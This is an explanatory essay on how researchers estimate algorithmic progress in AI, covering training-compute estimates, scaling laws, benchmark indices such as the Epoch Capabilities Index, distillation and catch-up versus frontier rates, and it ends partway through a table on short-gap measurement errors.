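# Estimating algorithmic progress in AI from aggregate research data

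## What algorithmic progress is and why it has to be inferred

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the reduction over time in the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), matching GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took about 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019. Better network designs, training procedures and data all contribute to such reductions.

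The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs that drive the most advanced AI. Compute is fairly easy to track. For the largest models it has grown about fivefold a year, and the biggest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ operations. Algorithms have no natural unit, so researchers mostly infer their contribution from the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain.

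### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. For a standard language model it is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

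During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually follows, and the pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. Older papers often report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss.

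Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the training text gets longer. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. It has steeply diminishing returns, so each equal cut in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

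### Moving the curve to the left

On a graph with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, any fixed set of methods traces a rising line. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, defines algorithmic progress as a shift of this line to the left, which means that a given capability takes less compute and a given amount of compute yields more capability.

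The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. If last year's methods needed $10^{24}$ FLOP to reach some loss and this year's need $2.5 \times 10^{23}$, the gain is 4. A developer who uses $10^{24}$ FLOP with the new methods gets a model that would have needed $4 \times 10^{24}$ with the old ones, and that larger number is the run's effective compute. If the developer also uses five times as much compute, effective compute rises by a factor of 20, since the two gains multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes better algorithms as having the same effect as a larger stock of chips.

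Hernandez and Brown made an early attempt at this measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). For 2012 to 2018, they multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute used in the largest experiments by a 25-fold gain in efficiency on an image-recognition task, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They defined this rise by imagining that the models of 2012 were scaled up, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until they matched the models of 2018.

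This definition counts better data as algorithmic progress, which is why Ho prefers the name "software progress". It also treats the old and new lines as parallel. If they are not, the gain depends on the scale at which one measures it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that gives a 2× gain in a small run and a 1,000× gain in a very large one. When the lines are not parallel, the direction of the comparison also matters. Ho pointed out in an earlier note, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, that scaling 2020's algorithms up to match those of 2024 need not give the same factor as scaling 2024's algorithms down to match those of 2020.

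Counting in FLOP rather than dollars also keeps hardware out of the figure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of "compute multipliers" that let a company reach the same score on a coding task for 5 million dollars instead of 10 million, and he guessed that together they amount to about 4× a year. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40%, and better engineering brings it back to 60%. If the company calls that recovery a 1.5× algorithmic gain and multiplies it by the growth in its compute, it counts part of the new hardware twice. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei's figure includes, but the accounting problem is real even if he is wrong about that.

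### Yearly factors and halving times

Some authors report the factor by which required compute falls in a year, and others the time it takes to halve. For a yearly factor $g$, the halving time in months is

$$T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln g},$$

and going the other way, $g = 2^{12/T}$. A rate of 3× a year is a halving about every 7.6 months.

| Yearly factor | Halving time (months) | Compute saved after one year | Gain after five years |
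|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.0 | 50% | 32× |
| 3× | 7.6 | 67% | 243× |
| 4× | 6.0 | 75% | 1,024× |
| 6× | 4.6 | 83% | 7,776× |
| 10× | 3.6 | 90% | 100,000× |
| 60× | 2.0 | 98% | about 780 million× |

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. The 700-fold fall in the compute needed to reach GPT-2-level loss is equivalent to about 2.5× a year, or a halving every nine months.

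Percentage reductions are a poor way to compare fast rates of progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, defines its efficiency metric as a yearly percentage reduction in compute. On that scale, efficiency gains of 10× and 60× a year are 90% and about 98%, which look similar, but after five years the cumulative gains differ by a factor of nearly 8,000.

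### A residual, like productivity in economics

Economists have had a version of this problem since the 1950s. An economy's output grows partly because it uses more labour and capital and partly because it uses them better. Nobody can observe the second part. In 1957 Robert Solow showed how to estimate it by subtracting the growth rates of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of national income, from the growth rate of output. What remains is called the growth of total factor productivity, or the Solow residual. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, repeats an older description of it as a "measure of our ignorance". It contains the innovation that economists want to measure, but also measurement error and the effects of omitted variables and a badly specified model.

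Algorithmic progress is a residual in the same sense. If $G$ is the efficiency gain since a reference date, then

$$\ln G = \ln C_{\text{ref}} - \ln C,$$

where $C$ is the compute that a developer actually used and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute that the reference-date methods would have needed for the same result. Both terms on the right are usually estimates, and their errors land in $G$.

If two models are released a year apart and the true gain is 3×, an analyst who underestimates the later model's compute by half will measure a gain of 6×, and the measured halving time will be 4.6 months instead of 7.6. If the models are five years apart, the same mistake only raises the measured gain from 3× a year to about 3.4×.

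An error in measured capability leads to an error in estimated compute, whose size depends on the slope of the curve relating capability to compute. If ten times the compute raises a model's score on some index by ten points, a three-point error in the score changes the compute estimate by a factor of about two. Training a model narrowly for the benchmarks raises its score more than its usefulness, and the excess then appears as algorithmic progress.

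Efficiency is harder to measure in AI than in economics in one respect. Solow could use market prices to weight his inputs, but there is no market rate of exchange between compute and capability, so researchers have to estimate one from a fitted scaling law or from the few models that happen to have similar scores. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that most measures of efficiency are latent variables. Analysts infer them through a model, and a different model can imply a different history. In their example from economics, adding a term for misallocated resources to a growth model reduces the growth attributed to new ideas, even though the underlying data are the same.

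Even an accurate residual may not show what caused it. Solow (2001), in *After “Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function”*, imagines one economy in which the same machines get cheaper to make and another in which machines cost the same to make but get more productive. Someone who sees only aggregates and price indexes cannot tell the two economies apart, though someone who looks closely at the machines can tell a jet from a propeller. Ho and colleagues have much the same problem with training data. They cannot tell from their model whether newer language models need less text because the text is better or because the algorithms learn more from it.

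Economists have spent decades reducing their residual by finding inputs they can measure, such as education. For AI, data quality is an obvious input to measure, but public datasets rarely record it.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) separates two rates that people often conflate under the phrase "algorithmic progress". Catch-up progress is how fast compute requirements fall for matching a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements raise the best available capability for a given amount of compute.

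Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates. It matters for how quickly a capability spreads to developers with smaller budgets. Frontier progress matters more for predicting what the largest developers will do next, but measuring it requires knowing how, for example, a 2012 design would perform with a 2026 training budget. Nobody runs that experiment, so researchers usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

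There are good reasons for the two rates to differ. A developer that is catching up knows the target is reachable and may know roughly how others reached it. It can also train on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. This reduced the follower's training compute thirtyfold or more, but it would not have helped anyone build a model better than BERT.

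Catch-up measurements can also understate progress, because they begin when a capability first appears and so miss whatever made it possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, a 2013 game-playing system, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more. No series that starts with AlphaGo would include that gain. Their figure is a rough guess, but it is a reason not to treat catch-up measurements as an upper bound on frontier progress.

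### Training and running a model

Training compute is also distinct from inference compute, which is the compute needed to run a trained model. Hernandez and Brown chose to study training because they cared more about which systems can be built than about what they cost to operate. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, which uses training compute less efficiently but reduces the compute needed for each answer.

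Byrnes complains that people quote estimates for training and inference side by side as if they confirmed each other. His examples for training are an 8-month halving time from Epoch AI and Amodei's 4× a year (6 months). His example for inference is 3× a year (about 7½ months), from a study of prices. He thinks inference improves mainly because companies distil ever-better large models into small ones.

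*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes the opposite view of the match between training and inference rates, and pools the two sets of estimates into one baseline. It first sets aside raw price declines, which range from 9× to 900× a year, because they also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training compute used to make models cheaper to run. Adjusted for hardware, the inference rate is close to the training rate. That seems like weak support for pooling, because two quantities can fall at the same speed for different reasons. If Byrnes is right about distillation, the inference rate also depends on large training runs continuing. The term "algorithmic progress", without qualification, is therefore best kept for training.

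### What makes an estimate aggregate

An aggregate estimate averages over data from many models, developers and years. Ho and colleagues, for example, fitted a single rate of progress to usable data on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Researchers can instead run experiments, training a model with and without one particular change and comparing the compute required. Experiments are better for measuring how much a specific invention contributed, but they are expensive at large scale, and the companies with the most relevant results publish few of them.

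Pooling lets errors in individual models partly cancel but also imposes assumptions. A fit in which efficiency depends only on the date treats all developers as equally good at any given time, an assumption that Ho made in one of his own papers and calls "clearly false". Averaging also makes progress look smoother than it was. Hernandez and Brown describe a set of 1,892 optimisation problems on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, and they attribute the steadiness of that trend partly to averaging over so many problems.

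Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress averages 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This includes progress in the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that follow pretraining. The error bars on the estimates he collected run from about 1.1× to 300×.

Estimates like these may not reveal a change of pace within months, since an average over a decade could be accurate and still be useless for spotting one. Detecting such a change has become pressing because AI systems now help with AI research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats a large, sustained rise in compute efficiency as one possible sign that they are speeding it up.

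Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so Ho's interval alone implies that effective compute is growing between 10-fold and 250-fold a year.

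## Assembling the data on compute, capability and dates

Estimating algorithmic progress from existing models rather than experiments requires data on how much compute went into each model, how capable it is and when it appeared. Compute data is the hardest to obtain, because the developers of the largest models mostly keep it secret.

### Training compute

Much of the literature takes its compute figures from a database that Epoch AI maintains. When a developer reports no figure, Epoch's staff prefer to count operations from the model's size and training text, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. If they can't, they work from the hardware. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it trained an image model called iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. A V100 can perform at most $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in the number format that OpenAI probably used, and large training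 runs typically achieve 30–50% of the maximum. At 30%, the estimate is

$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

At 50% it would be about $1.35 \times 10^{22}$. This is a mild case because OpenAI gave the chip-days. For GPT-4, Epoch had to rely on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

Epoch AI grades its entries by how far off they could be at 90% confidence, which is up to a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones such as GPT-4. The ratio between two "confident" entries with independent errors is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7, so a true gain of 3× over a year could show up as anything from 0.6× to 14×. For two "likely" entries, the factor is 26. Pooling many models doesn't reduce an error that most entries share and that grows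 over time.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would produce the model's scores. For leading models of 2024, it restricted the fit to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more efficient. These estimates cannot be used to measure algorithmic progress, because they depend on an assumption about efficiency, which is what the analyst is trying to measure. Epoch warns users to exclude them from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and labels them for that purpose.

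Disclosure of training compute has been getting worse. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found training compute to be among the topics on which they were most opaque. Several companies had first disclosed compute figures in the 2024 edition. One of them, AI21 Labs, reported $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP that year but gave no figure in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of recent US models have not directly reported their training compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models, and these are the inputs to both of the better estimation methods. Those three companies released 38 of the report's 95 notable models for 2025.

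In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Frontier compute was growing fivefold a year, so there had probably been larger runs whose compute outsiders could not estimate. The models with good compute data therefore come disproportionately from developers who publish their weights, and a rate of progress fitted to those models may not apply to developers who don't.

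### Whose compute counts

By the usual convention, a model's training compute covers only the training of that model. If a larger model generated some of its training text or answers for it to imitate, the larger model's compute doesn't count.

The omitted compute can exceed the recorded compute. Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters trains on them. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so writing the text takes $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, while training the student takes $6 \times 10^{22}$. The student's entry would omit nearly seven times as much compute as it records, not counting the teacher's own training. Stanford HAI cites research in which mixing synthetic with real text sped up training by as much as five to ten times but didn't improve the final model. In a dataset of models,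 such a speedup looks the same as a better algorithm.

Leaving the teacher model's training compute out of a student model's total is appropriate when measuring catch-up progress, but it inflates estimates of frontier progress. Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward one student would overcorrect, since the same teacher can be used to train many students and to serve paying customers. There is no agreed way to divide its training compute among these uses.

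Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, excluded distilled models from their main analysis, but they could only exclude those they knew about. They think it possible that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5 without disclosing it. Lineages can also be circular. DeepSeek partly distilled its V3 model from an early version of R1, which it had built on V2.5, and then built the released R1 on V3. When Ho, Denain and colleagues included the known distilled models, their central estimate of yearly efficiency gains fell only from about 6× to 5×. This is somewhat reassuring, although the main analysis may already have included distilled models that they hadn't identified.

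### Loss and single benchmarks

Pretraining loss on a fixed text is an attractive measure of capability because it improves smoothly, models have not reached its floor, and scaling laws predict it directly. But the comparison is fair only if every model is tested on the same text, the text was not in the training data, and the analyst corrects for how each model splits text into tokens, since longer tokens are harder to predict. A more serious problem for recent models is that loss hardly reflects post-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at solving mathematics problems without making it any better at predicting web pages.

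Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do reflect the effects of post-training, but they saturate. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and so would any weaker model. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they score somewhere in the middle, which often lasts less than a year. The usable range can also be narrower than 0–100%, because guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and mistakes in the answer key put the maximum below 100%.

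Developers can also tune their models to the tests. This wouldn't affect a trend if it inflated every model's score equally, but a commenter on Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggested that later models may be more heavily tuned, and that test questions may leak into training data as the years pass. Scher agreed that both were important limitations. Outsiders can't easily check for leaks, because none of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

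Ho, Denain and colleagues looked indirectly for tuning to benchmarks. Using only benchmarks created since 2024, they compared those on which at least one large developer had published a score with those on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group. The frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large (the average p-value was 0.22). But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and publishing a score on a benchmark is a loose proxy for training towards that benchmark.

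### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To get around saturation, Ho, Denain and colleagues combined many benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses their method for its continuously updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The data form a table of models and benchmarks in which most cells are empty. The original paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

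Each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve that relates a model's expected score to its capability:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, as an example. WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and the same rise takes about 13 points. A score of 59% on WeirdML and one of 72% on ARC-AGI therefore both imply a capability of about 150.

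The fit estimates the unknown capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table. This is possible because the tests given to different models overlap. If one model is evaluated on an easy test and a medium one, and another on the medium test and a hard one, the shared test places both models and all three tests on one scale.

The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit size, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes no predicted score. Epoch fixes both by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. It includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%, and it reports a 90% interval for each model's capability. Every update refits the whole table, so new results can change the capability estimates of older models.

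The fit does not use release dates or compute, so it does not assume the upward trend it finds over time. It does assume that one number can describe a model's capability. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude models tend to score higher than the fit predicts. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, several Claude models score lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models score higher.

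### Whether ten points always mean the same

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The data do not support so strong a claim, because nobody observes capability directly and the distances between models depend on the curve shape the analyst chooses. With the S-curve, going from 70% to 90% on a benchmark takes 1.6 times as much added capability as going from 50% to 70%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two steps are equal. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried both shapes, which fitted about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would still provide a good deal of information about which models are better, but very little about how much better they are.

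The index also depends on the mix of benchmarks. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and the paper's collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. As such tests make up more of the table, models trained for them score higher on the index. Ho, Denain and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets of benchmarks, and the frontier's yearly gain mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. So the trend doesn't depend on a few tests, but dropping benchmarks at random can't correct a bias that most of them share.

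Even if an index is perfectly linear, equal steps on it need not be equal on other measures. When Epoch launched the ECI, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Steady progress on the index therefore corresponds to exponential progress in time horizon, and it isn't obvious which of the two should count as capability.

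This dispute affects claims about how fast the frontier is rising, or about whether it sped up in 2024, as Epoch AI reports, because they depend on the spacing between scores. An analyst looking for a later model that matches an earlier one's score with less compute needs only the ranking, because stretching part of the scale leaves equal scores equal.

### Release dates

A model's release date is public and usually exact, but the research behind the model came earlier, by an interval that varies with how long the developer spent on training, testing and commercial planning. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that month is treated as the time between their methods, efficiency improved at a rate of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues point this out to warn against reading their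 data that way. If OpenAI's methods were a year newer than xAI's, the rate would be 5× a year. They may not have been newer at all, since two laboratories can differ in efficiency at the same time.

A lag between research and release biases a long trend if the lag changes over time, but a constant lag only moves every point by the same amount. Suppose efficiency appears to rise 3× a year over three years of releases, while the lag shrinks from twelve months to six. The underlying research then took three and a half years, so the true rate is about 2.6× a year.

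Even a model's release date can be unclear. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. The second scores 0.16 units higher, about as much as the frontier gained in three and a half months. An analyst who pairs the October score with the June date records that gain about four months too early.

### Post-training

No aggregate estimate properly covers post-training, because data on it are too scarce. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho attributes this to the lack of public figures for post-training compute. The main estimate he knew of for the yearly rate was Anthropic's 3× a year, which the company called informal and did not explain.

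The best available substitute is a rough calculation by Anson Ho and Arden Berg in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a GPT model would have needed to match the score of o1, which they assumed OpenAI had made from GPT-4o with extra reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much as GPT-4o. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and a similar comparison of Claude models, the gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×.

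This gain is a single jump, not a yearly rate, and part of it comes from running the model for longer. In the Claude comparison, Ho and Berg attributed roughly equal shares to reasoning training and to extra thinking when answering, so a tenfold gain would be about 3× from each. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens in Claude's answers by 10 to 20. The tests also favoured reasoning models, because the questions had answers that are easy to check. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch had suitable pairs of models.

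There is also a bias in the other direction. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes the improvement from both to compute. It therefore understates how much compute alone would have been needed to match o1, which makes the estimated gain too small. Ho and Berg couldn't check their result on many other model families because Google's Gemini models had no compute estimates, and Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points.

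Leaving post-training out of the compute figure caused little error for the first reasoning models, since it probably added less than 20%. Post-training compute has grown quickly since then. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that o3, which came four months after o1, used ten times as much reasoning compute. Once post-training takes as much compute as pretraining, leaving it out doubles the apparent efficiency gain.

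| Data choice | What speaks for it | Bias it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Only compute that developers report | Smallest errors | Overweights open developers |
| Compute estimated from hardware or model size | Covers more models | Large errors, which can share a direction |
| Compute inferred from benchmarks | Covers secretive developers | Assumes the efficiency under study |
| Keeping distilled models | Shows what followers pay | Overstates progress at the frontier |
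| Pretraining loss | Smooth and far from its limit | Misses most post-training gains |
| A single benchmark | Easy to interpret | Saturation hides gains; tuning inflates them |
| The ECI | Long series across many tests | Spacing depends on the assumed curve and the mix of tests |
| Release dates | Public and exact | A shrinking lag overstates the rate |
| Leaving out post-training compute | Avoids guessing at secret figures | Overstates gains if the scores include post-training |

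## Measuring the fall in compute at a fixed level of capability

The simplest way to turn such data into a rate of progress is to hold capability fixed and track how the compute needed to reach it falls:

1. Choose a level of capability, such as a score of 40 on some index.
2. Take the models that reach this level in order of release, and keep each one that used less training compute than all the earlier ones.
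3. Plot the logarithm of those models' compute against their release dates and fit a straight line.
4. Convert the slope into a yearly factor. If the base-10 logarithm of compute falls by $s$ a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of $10^s$ a year.

Suppose reaching a capability level took $10^{25}$ FLOP in March 2023 and $10^{24}$ in March 2025. The base-10 logarithm of compute fell by 1 in two years, so $s = 0.5$ and the rate is about 3.2× a year. If each compute figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true fall could be anywhere from 2.5-fold to 40-fold, and the yearly rate anywhere from 1.6× to 6.3×.

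This procedure measures catch-up progress without a scaling law, but it requires several models of similar capability whose compute is known, and such models are scarce. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried it as a check on their main estimate. The rates they found for different capability levels ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they called the method "quite unreliable".

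### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown measured progress in neural networks by how much compute they needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy, much as computer scientists have long judged sorting algorithms by how much work they need to reach a fixed result. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs in the ImageNet collection.

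The networks were small enough to retrain, so Hernandez and Brown didn't have to rely on other people's compute estimates. They trained public versions of AlexNet and 14 later designs, and got the figures for EfficientNet from its developers. For each network, they counted operations only up to the point where it matched AlexNet's accuracy. Counting all the compute used to train a finished model would often overstate how much that accuracy required, because many models were trained well past it.

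Five of the later designs set a new record for efficiency. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and by 2019 EfficientNet needed 44 times less. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and did half as much computation on each pass. This reduction means that the compute required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose 1.7× a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites another estimate, that compute requirements for image classification halved every nine months, so published rates differ considerably even in this well-documented field.

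Some of Hernandez and Brown's choices had large effects on the 44-fold figure. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Changing how the learning rate (the size of each training step) declined during training often made the later networks 2–4 times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's level, without meaningfully affecting their final accuracy. But the yearly rate is fairly robust because the series is so long. Dividing the total gain by four would only reduce the yearly rate from 1.7× to 1.4×.

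The rate also depended little on the chosen level of accuracy. The compute needed to match the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, halved every 17 months. The rate depended much more on the task, since the compute needed to match an early neural translation system fell 61-fold in three years.

### Language models, 2023 to 2025

In December 2025, Aaron Scher applied the method to recent language models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He took compute figures from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections, and measured capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, he fitted a line through the models that reached or passed it with less compute than any earlier model that had done so.

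| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16× |
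| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median of these rates is 16× a year, which means the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher also took a mean of the slopes, weighting the capability levels by his own judgement, and got 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, or a halving every two months. His overall estimate, which also draws on earlier research, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

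Much of the gap between the median of 16× and the weighted mean of 60× comes from one row of the table, the level of 45. Scher gave the three highest levels no weight. Leaving out the level of 45 as well lowers the weighted mean to 25×, while the median stays at about 16×, so the median is the better summary here.

The rows are also less independent than they look. GPT-4 is the first model on each of the four lowest lines, and five other lines end on the same day in September 2025. GPT-4 scored 21.5, so it used more compute than a score of 5 required in 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3 in 2022, but it isn't in the data because it has no compute estimate. When Scher kept only the most reliable compute estimates, which excluded GPT-4 and other models, the rate for a score of 5 fell from 16× to 3.2×, while the median over all levels fell only to 13×.

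Scher tested the lines by dropping one record-setting model at a time. For a score of 15, with six models, the rate stayed between 8× and 13×. For a score of 10, with three models, it ranged from 1.2× to about 10 million×.

A commenter on the post argued that the results mostly reflected two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median didn't change, and the weighted mean fell to 44×. The commenter agreed that the original claim was wrong, but thought the drop in the mean was still large given that it came from what was effectively one influential data point. They also suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. That seems right to me in principle, but the second rate would be hard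 to estimate because the developers of those models don't publish their compute.

Another objection was that training compute alone understates the compute reasoning models need to reach a given capability. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, and recent models reach those scores partly by doing more computation when they answer. Scher thinks this matters little, because running a model on a task usually takes little compute in absolute terms.

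His comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family shows roughly how large the problem is. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with one-eleventh of the training compute, which is equivalent to a fall of about 47× a year. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. The base versions, which had no reasoning training, scored about the same as each other despite the difference in training compute. So reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain, although better or synthetic training text might explain much of the rest.

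The method also has a bias that more data won't remove. It keeps the lowest compute figure at each level, so it tends to select models whose compute Epoch has underestimated. Suppose ten models all used the same compute, and the estimates have a typical error of a factor of two. The lowest of the ten estimates will on average be about a third of the true figure, and the fitted line will slope downwards even though nothing has improved. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because the database had wrong entries for a couple of models.

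Even so, every level with at least three models gave a rate of 9× or more in the main analysis. This is decent evidence that catch-up progress, including post-training, was faster than Scher's previous estimate of 3× a year, and the commenter agreed that 3× was too low. Their forecasts were also similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. For a score of 65 a year later, Scher predicted a minimum of $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and the commenter predicted $3 \times 10^{23}$, which are falls of 20× and 13×.

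The 60× figure nevertheless appears in the policy literature. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of estimates from 3× to 60× a year. If a dangerous capability takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today, a regulator would have to lower a compute threshold to $10^{24}$ FLOP after about 25 months at 3× a year, or after less than seven months at 60×.

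### Short gaps and absurd rates

If two equally capable models came out $m$ months apart and the later one used $R$ times less compute, the yearly rate of progress is $R^{12/m}$. Any error factor in $R$ is raised to the same power. The table extends the earlier example to shorter gaps, again assuming that true progress is 3× a year and the measured ratio is too large by a factor of two.

| Time between models | Measured yearly rate |
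|---|---|
| 1 month | about 12,000× |
| 3 months | 48× |
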